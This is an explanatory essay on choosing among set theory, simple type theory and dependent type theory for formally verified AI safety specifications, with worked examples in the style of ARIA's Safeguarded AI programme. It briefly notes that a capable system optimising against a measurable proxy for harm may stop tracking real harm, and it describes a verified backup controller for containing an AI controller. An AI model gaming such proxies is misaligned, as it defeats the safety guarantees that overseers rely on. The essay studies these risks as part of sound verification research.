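# Set theory, simple type theory or dependent type theory for machine-checked AI safety specifications

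## Formal specifications, proof assistants and logical foundations

A machine-checked safety claim is a statement about how an AI system will behave, written in a formal logic, with a proof that a computer program has checked at every step. People or AI systems write the definitions, statements and proofs in a proof assistant, a program that rejects any proof with a gap in it. Every proof assistant is based on a foundation, which is the formal logic and axioms that determine which sentences are well formed and which inferences are valid. The three families of foundation in common use are set theory, simple type theory and dependent type theory. Each has strengths and weaknesses that affect anyone who writes a safety claim in it.

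### World model, specification, verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches meant to give AI systems high-assurance quantitative guarantees. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

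Suppose a program controls the outlet valve of a water tank. The world model might put the inflow at 0 to 3 litres a minute and the outflow through an open valve at 4, with a small probability that the valve sticks shut. The specification might require the chance of an overflow in any year to stay below one in a thousand. The certificate is a proof that the program meets this specification in the model. If a burst main sends in 10 litres a minute, the tank overflows but the proof is still correct, because it is about the model, where inflow never exceeds 3 litres a minute.

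This pattern is older than AI safety. *Foundations* (Avigad, 2020), a handbook chapter on the logics behind proof assistants, describes ordinary hardware and software verification in much the same way, as writing a mathematical description of a system, specifying the desired properties and proving that the description satisfies them. But unlike a chip or a compiler, the surroundings of an AI system are not close to being a mathematical object. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, regards the match between a formal definition and real-world constraints as inherently imprecise. His standing complaint is that computer security researchers have often formalised protocols in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted, whether a proof of correctness or a spurious attack.

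### What a person must read and what the machine checks

A formal development has five layers. The first, at the bottom, is the foundation. The second is the proof kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that must be correct for any verdict to be reliable. The third is the library, a collection of definitions and theorems from earlier work, such as Lean's Mathlib. The fourth is the specification, together with the world model it refers to and the theorem that the system meets the specification. The fifth is the proof, usually a script of commands, called tactics, that guide the proof assistant towards a complete derivation.

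Once the proof kernel has accepted a proof, nobody has to read it, even if a language model wrote it in a hundred thousand ugly lines. A person does have to read the specification and every definition it uses, including those deep in the library. If the theorem mentions a probability measure, for example, the library's definition of a probability measure is part of the safety claim. The library's theorems don't need to be read, because the machine has checked their proofs too. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), acceptance by the proof kernel establishes that one particular formal statement follows in the declared logic from the declared axioms and dependencies.

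The developers of Lean, a proof assistant popular among mathematicians, recommend a procedure based on this division of labour for proofs that may be malicious, among which they include unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The person who wants the proof works in a trusted environment to write a "challenge" file, which states the theorems and leaves the proofs blank. Another party, trusted or not, submits a file with the proofs filled in. A tool named comparator then checks that the theorem statements and every definition they use match exactly in both files, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that several independently written proof kernels accept them. The person who wants the proof must still trust the logic itself, the tool, the sandbox it runs in and whoever wrote or read the challenge file, and must assume that no bug is common to all the kernels.

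A program called the elaborator also sits between the reader and the proof kernel. It fills in what people leave out when they write in convenient notation. For example, given x + y, where x and y are integers, it works out that the plus sign means integer addition. The proof kernel checks the filled-in expression while the reader sees the short one, so custom notation can make a theorem look like something it is not. Lean's developers advise checking carefully for this where there is doubt.

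### Two ways to keep false theorems out

The first of the two common designs arose from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) ran on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB, and stored proofs filled it. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) explains how this can be safe. ML, the system's programming language, lets a programmer declare an abstract type, a kind of data that other code can handle only through a fixed set of functions. Milner declared an abstract type `thm` for theorems and made the logic's inference rules the only functions that create values of that type.

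*Computational Logic* (2017) gives the rule for "and" as an example. The function CONJ takes a theorem that φ follows from assumptions Γ and a theorem that ψ follows from assumptions Δ, and returns the theorem that φ ∧ ψ follows from Γ and Δ together. Code that constructs a `thm` without using such rules fails ML's type check, so tactics don't need to be trusted. An LCF tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, plus a function that should turn proofs of the subgoals into the theorem. If the tactic has a bug, that function may fail or return a different theorem, which wastes the user's work but can't produce a false theorem.

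Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants work this way, and the trusted part can be very small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) reports that HOL Light's proof kernel is several hundred lines of code.

The other design keeps the proofs. It comes naturally with dependent type theory, where a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. A proof of A → B, for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has a given type, and anyone can recheck the stored term. A system meets the "de Bruijn criterion", named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small independent program can do this rechecking. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents such a program for Lean. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's own proof kernel but is still fast enough to recheck all of Mathlib.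 A checker for Lean has more to do than one for HOL. Its tasks include inferring types, reducing terms by computation, and testing whether two expressions are equal by definition (ammkrn, *What is the kernel?*).

In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) argues against storing proofs, calling them unnecessary and "a huge waste of space". In 2022, however, he conceded the main point on the other side, that a sceptic has to trust an LCF-style proof kernel because it delivers no certificate for independent checking. For AI safety claims, this matters more than disk space, because an auditor who distrusts the developer's software can check a stored proof with their own checker. With an LCF-style system, the auditor must rerun the proof script on a trusted copy of the system or rely on proof export, which only some of these systems support.

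Proof theorists have also criticized stored proof terms. Miller (2026), in *Proof Theory and Dependent Type Theory*, objects that choosing a dependent type theory fixes both the logic and what counts as a proof, when these are separate choices. The usual checkers are also deterministic, so the proof has to include every detail. If a step proves A because A is already among the assumptions, the stored proof must name that assumption. A checker that can search could find it unaided, which would make the stored proof shorter, but checking would be slower and there would be more code to trust.

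Neither design is tied to one foundation. Isabelle's LCF-style proof kernel also supports a set theory, Isabelle/ZF, and the set-theoretic system Metamath works with explicit proofs. The 2019 survey lists Mizar, another set-theoretic system, among those with no separate proof kernel, so its users have to trust the whole program.

### The three foundations

In set theory every object is a set, and the only primitive relation is membership, x ∈ y. The usual axioms, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), state when two sets are equal and which sets exist. Other mathematical objects are encoded as sets. The ordered pair (x, y) is the set {{x}, {x, y}}, a function is a set of ordered pairs, and the number 3 is the set {0, 1, 2}. Besides Mizar, Metamath and Isabelle/ZF, the set-theoretic systems include TLA+, a language in which engineers specify concurrent and distributed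 systems, and Megalodon, a checker for set theory formulated in a higher-order logic.

In simple type theory, also known as higher-order logic or HOL, every term has a type, which is either basic or built from simpler types, such as α → β, the type of functions from α to β. An expression that adds a number to a list has no type, so the proof assistant rejects it before any proof begins. Types cannot depend on values, so there is a type of lists of real numbers but no type of lists of length n, where n is a variable. Alonzo Church published the theory in 1940, and Michael Gordon used it to verify hardware in the 1980s. The main proof assistants based on it are Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and HOL4.

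Dependent type theory allows types to mention values. For example, Fin n is the type of natural numbers below n, and Vec α n, the type of n-tuples of elements of α, can be defined as the functions from Fin n to α. Types, propositions and proofs are all expressions of a single language, which makes the rules for well-formed expressions more complicated. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda belong to this family. According to Yang, Guilloud and Kunčak (2026), in *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?*, Lean and Rocq dominate the field even though such systems are typically harder to implement and validate than first-order logic with the ZFC axioms. The paper defines dependent function types inside set theory, as sets of functions, and proves their typing rules as theorems. So the foundations differ more in how easily they express things than in what they can express.

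### One statement in three styles

Take the statement that every element of a list of length n has an index below n, with indices counted from 0. In set theory, with the vocabulary of the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory List*, which develops lists in Isabelle/ZF, it could read:

```
∀A. ∀n ∈ ℕ. ∀l ∈ list(A). length(l) = n →
    ∀x ∈ set_of_list(l). ∃i ∈ n. nth(i, l) = x
```

The condition i ∈ n means that i is less than n, because the number n is the set of all smaller numbers. Membership conditions take the place of types. If the author omits l ∈ list(A), the formula is still grammatical, but it now applies to the "length" of every set, including the set that represents π.

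In higher-order logic the theorem is shorter. Hurd, in *Package list-nth*, has it in a slightly stronger form, as an equivalence:

```
∀x l. x ∈ toSet l ⇔ ∃i. i < length l ∧ x = nth i l
```

Here n appears only as `length l`. The set A is omitted because the proof assistant infers that l is a list over some type and x is an element of that type. The library declares lists once. For Isabelle/HOL, Nipkow's *Theory List* declares a type `'a list` whose members are either empty or an element joined to a shorter list. But `nth i l` is a legitimate term of the right type even when i is too large. It still has some value, but Hurd's theorems specify that value only for indices below the length.

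A version in Lean, which uses dependent types, is:

```
∀ (α : Type) (l : List α) (x : α), x ∈ l →
    ∃ (i : Nat) (h : i < l.length), l[i] = x
```

The new item is h, a proof that i is in range. In Lean the expression `l[i]` comes with an obligation to prove i < l.length, and without that proof the statement does not compile. (Lean also has the form `l[i]!`, which demands no proof and falls back on a default value, so an author in a hurry can bring the looseness back.) One can go further and put the length into the type:

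```
∀ (α : Type) (n : Nat) (v : Vec α n) (x : α), x ∈ v →
    ∃ (i : Fin n), v i = x
```

Now an index cannot be out of range, and with vectors defined as functions from Fin n, the theorem is little more than the definition of "element of v". The drawback is that different expressions can stand for what a mathematician would call the same type, as with Vec α (n + 0) and Vec α (0 + n). The type checker accepts one in place of the other only if it can compute them to a common form or the user supplies a proof that they are equal.

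### How to judge a foundation

Avigad wants a foundation to be appropriate to the task, simple and expressive. He notes that simplicity and expressiveness conflict, because a richer language brings the user's text closer to what the proof kernel checks but makes the kernel harder to get right. Choosing a foundation for AI safety specifications raises four practical questions.

The first question is what the foundation can express directly, since readers of a specification must decode every encoding. The second is how much of the proof the machine can find unaided. Jiang and colleagues treat automation as separate from the logic because it depends on the theory at hand, the library, the external tools and the computing budget, so judging "HOL" or "Lean" on automation partly means judging decades of engineering. The third question is what the library already contains. A safety claim like the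 one about the water tank needs probability theory and a theory of systems that change over time. If these are missing, a team has to write the definitions itself and could make a mistake in any of them. The last question is what one must trust: the consistency of the axioms, the proof kernel, the elaborator, and a human reading of the definitions. Dependent types can move some of that reading to the machine, as the index proof in the Lean example does, but the proof kernel that checks them is a larger program.

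## What a safety specification and a world model must be able to say

Comparing foundations by what they can express requires a list of things worth expressing. The most explicit list for AI safety is in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an April 2024 call for theoretical work from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The call sets out what a future modelling language should cover. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the programme behind it, a £59 million effort that Dalrymple set up to model and verify critical systems with the help of AI. Applicants had to state their problems using formal criteria that a proof assistant such as Lean 4 could in principle encode, but ARIA left the choice of foundation open. ARIA now lists 22 theory projects and wants them to produce a single definition of the language or languages, about as long as a dissertation.

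### Kinds of world model

ARIA hoped to cover many, if not all, of about twenty kinds of model. The Markov decision process is one of the simplest that includes a decision-maker. At each step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Differential equations describe quantities that change continuously. In the water tank of the previous section, the level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden jumps, as when the valve opens and a different equation takes over. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable in terms of its causes. To predict the effect of forcing the valve open, one replaces the valve's equation with the value "open" and leaves the other equations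 unchanged. The list also includes games with several players and probabilistic programs, which ARIA takes to include large language models.

These models differ greatly in what they require of a logic. A finite Markov decision process is a table of numbers. A stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to an ordinary differential equation, assigns probabilities to sets of continuous paths, and defining it takes a good deal of measure theory. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) wanted to allow any σ-compact state space, meaning any space that countably many compact pieces cover, whether or not it is finite, discrete or finite-dimensional. The real line qualifies because the intervals from −n to n cover it. Some infinite-dimensional spaces also qualify, but the space of all continuous temperature profiles along a rod, with the usual distance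 between functions, does not.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The call names three kinds of uncertainty that a world model should be able to combine: probability, nondeterminism and partiality. Nondeterminism, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, means that several things could happen and the model attaches no probabilities to them. Partiality means that a process may produce no result, as when a program never halts.

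Dalrymple argues that probability is not enough because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure. Human behaviour is a practical case. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the source of the three-part scheme described earlier, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the world model instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of these behaviours.

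A credal set represents probability and nondeterminism together. It is a set of probability measures that contains every mixture of its members. For a coin that may be slightly bent, it could be all the measures that put the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. A set with one member represents ordinary probability, and the set of all measures represents pure nondeterminism. Credal sets can also represent partiality if the probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the shortfall as the chance of no result.

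When a model combines randomness with nondeterminism, the order of two steps can matter, which Dalrymple lists among the open problems. Suppose a coin toss is random and an opponent's call of heads or tails is nondeterministic. If the opponent calls first, the call matches the coin with probability one half. If the coin lands first and the opponent may look, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Writing the two steps in the wrong order therefore produces a different world model.

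### Composition and relations between models

Nobody can write a model of a power grid or an epidemic in one piece, so ARIA wanted models to combine in three ways. A system may switch between modes, as the tank does when its valve sticks. Systems may run side by side with matching values at their shared boundary, so that what leaves one tank enters the next. The behaviour of one model may also set the parameters of another, as a rainfall model could set the tank's inflow.

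The language should also let users state and verify how two models of the same thing are related. The models may behave identically, one may be a sound abstraction of the other, or they may be approximately equal. A sound abstraction allows everything the detailed model allows, and perhaps more. For example, a tank model that requires only that inflow be between 0 and 3 litres a minute is a sound abstraction of any rainfall model that stays within those limits, so a safety bound for the tank model also holds for the rainfall model. Two models are approximately equal if no event's probability differs by more than some small δ between them. An event with probability at most ε in one model then has probability at most ε + δ in the other.

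The language must also be able to express neural networks, since the controller may be one. According to Dalrymple, this is no problem in theory, because a neural network is mathematically just a continuous function. The difficulty is size, because ARIA asked for networks of a hundred million parameters and for a way to reason about their internal structure.

### One bound for every model in a class

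What ARIA ultimately wants to prove has a simple form, for which it credits a suggestion by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. The world model describes a class of probabilistic models, and for every model in the class, the probability of harm from deploying the system must stay below a bound set by society's tolerance for risk:

```
∀M ∈ Models. P_M(harm under controller C) ≤ ε
```

The controller C is fixed before M varies, so the same controller has to be safe in all the models. Proving that each model has some safe controller would be easier, but it wouldn't help an operator who doesn't know which model is right. Tests cannot establish that one controller is safe in all the models because, as Dalrymple points out, an evaluation covers a finite set of questions, while the guarantee has to cover an infinite family of conditions.

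The thesis also gives a more detailed pattern for such claims: for all values of parameters θ, if condition A holds at time t₀, then condition B holds at time t₁ with probability between l and u. The times and the probability limits may depend on θ.

### A machine with three states

A small example shows most of what a safety specification and a world model must express. A machine is working (W), degraded (D) or has caused harm (H), and harm is permanent. The available actions depend on the state. In W the controller can run the machine or pause it, in D it can repair it or pause it, and in H it can only pause it.

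Take the controller that runs the machine in W and repairs it in D. Running wears the machine down with probability p per step. A repair goes wrong and injures someone with probability q, and otherwise returns the machine to W. The chances of moving from the state on the left to the state at the top are:

| | W | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| **D** | 1 − q | 0 | q |
| **H** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

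The engineers know only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.02 and q between 0.05 and 0.10. The model class contains one model for each pair of values in these ranges.

How likely is harm within three steps, starting from W? The machine can degrade at once and then cause harm, which has probability pq. Or it can work for one more step, degrade and then cause harm, which has probability (1 − p)pq. There is no other way, because a machine that degrades and is back in W after two steps needs at least two more to reach H. The total is

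```
pq + (1 − p)pq = pq(2 − p)
```

The chance of harm grows with q and, for p below 1, with p, so the worst case is p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, which gives 0.002 × 1.98 = 0.00396. A bound of 0.004 therefore holds for the whole class.

At the midpoint of both ranges, p = 0.015 and q = 0.075, the chance of harm is only about 0.0022. An analyst who used only this model could correctly prove a bound of 0.003, and the proof assistant would accept the proof, but the bound does not hold for every model in the class. Averaging does not fix this, because if every pair in the two ranges is equally likely, the average chance of harm is again about 0.0022.

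The statement "p lies between 0.01 and 0.02" is also ambiguous. Either p has one unknown value throughout, or it may change from step to step within the range. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* fits the second reading, since its world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. For harm within three steps, the two readings give the same worst case, because the highest p and q are the worst at every step. They differ on the probability that the machine works through the first step and degrades in the second. With one fixed p, this probability is (1 − p)p, which is at most 0.0196. If p may change, it can reach 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The difference is tiny here, but a specification has to make clear which reading is meant.

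### What the machine requires of a logic

Written out, the claim is:

```
∀p ∈ [0.01, 0.02]. ∀q ∈ [0.05, 0.10].
    P_{p,q}(harm within 3 steps, starting from W) ≤ 0.004
```

It fits Dalrymple's pattern if we let θ be the pair (p, q), allow the probability itself to depend on θ, and take A to be "in W at time 0" and B to be "in H at time 3".

A foundation needs some way to handle sets of available actions that depend on the state. In this model, "repair" is unavailable in W, where the machine is already working. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses one set of actions for all states, so an author who followed it would have to invent an outcome for "repair" in W and make sure it never affected the result.

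The logic must also quantify over models. In this example, two real numbers (p, q) identify a model, and there are infinitely many such pairs, so nobody can check them one at a time. In general, a model is a function from states and actions to probability measures or sets of such measures, so the logic needs variables that range over these functions.

The specification and world model must also express real-valued probabilities. For given fractions p and q, the sum is basic arithmetic, but p and q range over intervals of real numbers, and continuous states would require measure theory. The margin between 0.00396 and 0.004 is one per cent, so careless rounding could determine the result.

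Finally, the claim involves time. "Harm within three steps" is a property of a path through the states, and it is equivalent to "in H at step three" only because harm is permanent. If the machine could recover from H, the second phrase would miss harm that occurred at step two and was gone by step three. The claim also needs a time horizon, because the machine will eventually degrade and each repair carries at least a 5 per cent risk of harm, so the probability of harm approaches 1 as repairs are repeated.

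### Harm compared with doing nothing

Some harm would happen anyway, and it seems wrong to count it against the AI system. Dalrymple's thesis has an example of a specification that leaves it out. In slightly simplified notation:

```
P_ω( ∃v. Harmed(v)(World(AI)(ω))
         ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(World(DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 0.0001
```

Here v is a person and ω stands for everything unknown, such as the weather or the state of a bearing. The formula compares two histories with the same ω, one in which the AI system is in control and one in which it does nothing. The probability that some person is harmed in the first history but unharmed in the second must stay below one in ten thousand.

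If a paused machine stays in the state it is in, doing nothing from W never leads to harm. The two ways of counting then agree, and the class still satisfies the bound of 0.004. (It fails the thesis's stricter figure even in the best case, where the chance of harm is about 0.001.)

Suppose that inaction is dangerous too, and that a particular person is harmed with probability 0.004 whether the AI system acts or not. The formula gives 0 if the same unknown events cause the harm either way, and 0.004 if the events never coincide. A Markov decision process cannot represent this difference, because it contains only the separate probabilities for each course of action. The specification needs a world model that represents what would have happened otherwise, which is one reason to have structural causal models on the list.

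The formula also contains moral choices. Under it, an AI system that saves ten people but injures an eleventh, who would otherwise have been fine, has caused harm, while one that watches somebody drown has not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a different definition in an appendix, based on causal models with a utility for each outcome. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Under this definition, watching somebody drown is harm if the default is that lifeguards rescue swimmers. Either definition can be stated in any of the three foundations, so choosing a foundation doesn't settle which definition is right.

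### What the 2026 thesis kept and changed

*Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme thesis, by then programme director Nora Ammann, keeps almost all of the requirements above. State spaces still need only be σ-compact, the dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic, and the framework must represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Specifications are still probabilistic claims about behaviour over time and counterfactual queries, with harm relative to doing nothing as the example. The thesis is firmer about the underlying mathematics, which Ammann expects to be category theory.

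The purpose of the tools has changed more. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI was improving faster than he had expected, so many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work and, according to Ammann, moved the £18 million set aside for it to tooling. The original plan focused on AI controllers for physical systems, but the tools are now also for verifying software and hardware. Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

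This makes the early specifications easier to express. "The firewall never passes a packet that its rules forbid" involves no probability, differential equations or class of models, and all three families of foundation have long been used for claims of that kind. Ammann still wants to move from discrete to continuous systems, and from deterministic models to probabilistic and then imprecise ones. A foundation chosen only for the firewall might therefore have to support specifications for the machine later. For some scientific models, such as those of climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may mean checking consistency instead of correctness.

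### Whether anyone knows what to specify

All of this assumes that somebody can say what the system ought to do. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, doubts that anyone can for most systems. *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that proof is expensive but specification is the difficult part. Experts know how to build a verified version of the GCC compiler, at great expense, but nobody could verify a web browser, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

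Galois bases this on its experience with PDF, a format with a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Programs that open PDF files try to repair faulty ones, and each does it a little differently. For most files in a large collection, Galois could not tell whether the file was good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do.

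Harm is harder to define than a file format. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They see no easy way to formalise "never gives harmful advice" for a chatbot, and warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

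The programme's 2024 thesis presents its tooling work as a challenge to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Ammann wrote before becoming director, gives a fuller answer. It argues that a safety specification can define the states that the system must not enter in one particular setting, without capturing everything people want, and leave performance to a separate specification. An example from Galois supports this, though Galois uses it for another purpose. Rust's compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will make no memory errors, whatever else the program does. Likewise, the specification for the three-state machine need not cover what the machine produces, but somebody must still decide whether a near miss counts as H and find evidence that p never exceeds 0.02.

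Ammann's reply also describes a design with two controllers. The AI system stays in charge only while a simpler, verified backup could still restore safety. For the tank, the backup takes over and opens the valve while there is still time to prevent an overflow. The engineers then need only specify "no overflow" rather than "good water management". This works well where the dangerous states are physical and easy to name, but much less well for a system that talks to people. A commenter on the reply asked how one would write a specification that an AI system won't exploit human psychology, and Ammann does not offer one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, went further and called it "risible" to claim that non-trivial safety properties can be specified and verified.

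The programme's new priorities are consistent with Galois's view, though ARIA gives other reasons for them. Galois lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels as natural to formalise, and three of the four are among the example applications in the 2026 thesis. For other systems, Ammann relies on research into how people and AI systems can write and audit specifications together, with tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

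## Set theory as a specification language

Set theory has the smallest vocabulary of the three foundations, and engineers have long used it to specify chips, databases and cloud services. Lamport and Paulson (1999) argue in *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?* that it serves this purpose better than most typed languages, and they sketch a small language to show how. Lamport designed TLA+, and Paulson had already built a similar language in Isabelle.

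### The parts of the language

The logic is first-order, with equality, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", whose variables range over sets. Lamport and Paulson add a choice operator. The expression `choose x. P(x)` stands for some value that satisfies P, or for an arbitrary value if nothing does. For example, 1/x can be defined as `choose y. y ∈ ℝ ∧ x · y = 1`. Definitions are only abbreviations, so a reader can always expand them, and they can never introduce a contradiction.

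The choice operator is easy to misuse in a world model. Suppose an engineer sets the water tank's inflow to `choose r. r ∈ ℝ ∧ 0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ 3`, intending to allow any value in that range. The expression stands for one fixed but unknown number, so the inflow never changes in this model. Merz warns in *The Specification Language TLA+* that choice is deterministic and so differs fundamentally from nondeterminism.

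Naive set theory allows a set {x : P(x)} for any condition P, which leads to Russell's paradox. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. ZFC avoids this by restricting comprehension to the form {x ∈ S : P(x)}, which selects elements from a set S that already exists. With the condition x ∉ x, this gives the set of elements of S that are not members of themselves. That set cannot be an element of S, because the contradiction would return. Since this holds for any S, no set contains everything.

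A function f has a set as its domain, and the value of f[x] is specified only for x in that domain. For any other x, f[x] still has some value, as 1/0 does, but we don't know what it is. The notation S → T stands for the set of functions from S to T, and [x ∈ S ↦ e(x)] for the function that takes each x in S to e(x). Textbooks build functions out of ordered pairs, but Lamport and Paulson prefer to treat them as primitive because the construction makes no difference to people writing specifications.

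Some operations on sets, such as union, can't be functions. The union ⋃S is defined for every set S, so the function's domain would have to contain all sets, and no set does. Lamport and Paulson call such an operation an operator. First-order formulas can quantify over functions, because functions are sets, but not over operators. A safety claim has to cover every model in a class, so the specification must represent models as functions or other sets.

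### The three-state machine without types

Here are the states of the machine from the previous section, the actions available in each, the possible controllers, and the probability distributions over states:

```
State  ≜ {"W", "D", "H"}
Avail  ≜ [s ∈ State ↦ if s = "W" then {"run", "pause"}
                      else if s = "D" then {"repair", "pause"}
                      else {"pause"}]
Policy ≜ {π ∈ (State → {"run", "repair", "pause"}) :
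              ∀s ∈ State. π[s] ∈ Avail[s]}
Dist   ≜ {d ∈ (State → ℝ) : (∀s ∈ State. d[s] ≥ 0)
              ∧ d["W"] + d["D"] + d["H"] = 1}
```

A controller belongs to Policy only if it picks an available action in every state. A model M maps each state s to a function M[s], which maps each action a in Avail[s] to a distribution M[s][a] in Dist. Because "repair" is not in the domain of M["W"], no model needs an invented outcome for "repair" in W.

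Let T(p, q) be the model with wear probability p and repair risk q. Pausing leaves the state unchanged, and the other probabilities come from the table given earlier. The model class and the chance of harm within n steps are then:

```
Models ≜ {T(p, q) : p ∈ {x ∈ ℝ : 0.01 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 0.02},
                    q ∈ {x ∈ ℝ : 0.05 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 0.10}}

Harm(M, π)[n ∈ ℕ] ≜ [s ∈ State ↦
    if s = "H" then 1
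    else if n = 0 then 0
    else Σ t ∈ State. M[s][π[s]][t] · Harm(M, π)[n − 1][t]]
```

The recursion has three cases. If harm has already occurred, the chance is 1. If no steps remain, it is 0. Otherwise it is the average, over the possible next states, of the chance of harm in the remaining n − 1 steps. With C as the same run-and-repair controller as before, the safety claim is short:

```
∀M ∈ Models. Harm(M, C)[3]["W"] ≤ 0.004
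```

Membership conditions take the place of types here, as in the earlier statement about lists. If an author wrote the claim as "for all p and q, if 0.01 ≤ p ≤ 0.02 and 0.05 ≤ q ≤ 0.10, then…" and forgot to add that p and q are real numbers, it would probably be impossible to prove, because the laws of arithmetic don't determine whether 0.01 ≤ p when p is, say, a set of controllers.

### Lamport and Paulson's case against types

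The paper by Lamport and Paulson grew out of "Types Considered Harmful", a diatribe that Lamport wrote in the mid-1990s. Paulson was one of the journal referees for it, and the two then wrote a more balanced version together. Lamport has since admitted that some of his original arguments were "not terribly sound", since he knew almost nothing about type theory. The journal's editors presented even the joint paper as a polemic.

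One of its two opening examples concerns an array A that takes natural numbers to natural numbers, with natural-number variables i and j. Is the formula A[i − j] = A[i − j] true when i − j is negative? In ordinary logic it is, because everything equals itself. A typed logic may reject the formula, since i − j might not be a legal index. But in one textbook that states its typing rules carefully, the same rules also reject

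```
(i − j ≥ 0) ⇒ (A[i − j] = A[i − j])
```

although the condition guarantees a legal index. It would be awkward to use such a logic for a program that tests i − j ≥ 0 before it writes to A[i − j]. Another textbook escapes the problem by having only integers and no type of natural numbers. It also makes every function total, so that division by zero gives zero, and it has no arrays indexed from 0 to 99.

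The other example is an algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it is correct for all integers, it ought to be correct for all natural numbers. This follows immediately in set theory because ℕ is a subset of ℤ, but not in many typed formalisms, where a variable's type can change what a statement means. The assignment n := n − 1 always succeeds if n is an integer, but if n is a natural number it may succeed only when n > 0. When Lamport and Paulson raised this example, people objected that changing a variable's type changes the program. Lamport and Paulson replied that the algorithm is abstract, and that an informal description of Euclid's method covers both cases. Users of a typed system can usually recover the result by converting natural numbers to integers first, so the problem is more an inconvenience than a barrier.

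They also claim more broadly that no simple type system is as expressive as untyped set theory. Lamport had encountered this problem in a specification of a distributed system, where a node receives one kind of message and sends others that share many of its fields. In set theory, a single operator, Copy, transfers the fields that two records have in common. A simple type system would need a separate Copy for every pair of message types. In practice, the specification's author would define one message type with all the fields and ignore the irrelevant ones, which gives up most of the benefit of types.

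More powerful type systems can handle the array example. The proof assistant PVS has predicate subtypes, which can define the natural numbers as the integers n with n ≥ 0, and it accepts the guarded formula above. Lamport and Paulson object that such a formula cannot be freely split into separate definitions. If an author defines Q as A[i − j] = A[i − j] and then writes (i − j ≥ 0) ⇒ Q, the definition of Q fails the type check because it does not include the condition i − j ≥ 0. Type checking also becomes undecidable, so users have to prove some of the type conditions themselves.

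They illustrate this with a loop that adds items to a list s, removes them, and keeps the length of s in n. The loop removes an item only when n > 0, so it never takes one from an empty list. But a type checker can't verify this if the declarations specify only that n is a number and s is a list. They would also have to specify that n is always the length of s, and proving that is most of the correctness proof.

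Lamport and Paulson accept that dependent type theories may be expressive enough for almost any specification, but dismiss them as "extremely complicated" and not widely used. The second objection is out of date because many people now use Lean and Rocq.

### What they concede to types

Both set theory and typed languages have traps. Suppose a program repeatedly reduces n by 1, and n′ is the value of n after a step. In set theory, the formulas n′ = n − 1 and n = n′ + 1 are not equivalent. If n is 4, some value v that is not a number might satisfy 4 = v + 1, and the second formula would then allow n to become v. Types prevent this, but if n has the type of natural numbers, n′ = n − 1 implicitly requires n > 0, so the step is impossible at zero. Lamport once overlooked this and wrote incorrect proofs of several algorithms.

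The paper makes two substantial concessions. The first is that type checking can be useful for specifications that nobody verifies, which in 1999 were the large majority. Lamport and Paulson believe that anyone who writes a rigorous proof will soon find any error that a type checker would have caught, but without a proof, the type checker may be the only thing that catches it. Windley (1994) had made this point against Lamport's draft in *Re: Types Considered Harmful*, drawing on experience of teaching the specification language Z. Students without a checker handed in anything "filled with lots of neat symbols", while students with one submitted fairly good work. Windley concluded that types help most people more than they hinder them, even if brilliant mathematicians do better without them.

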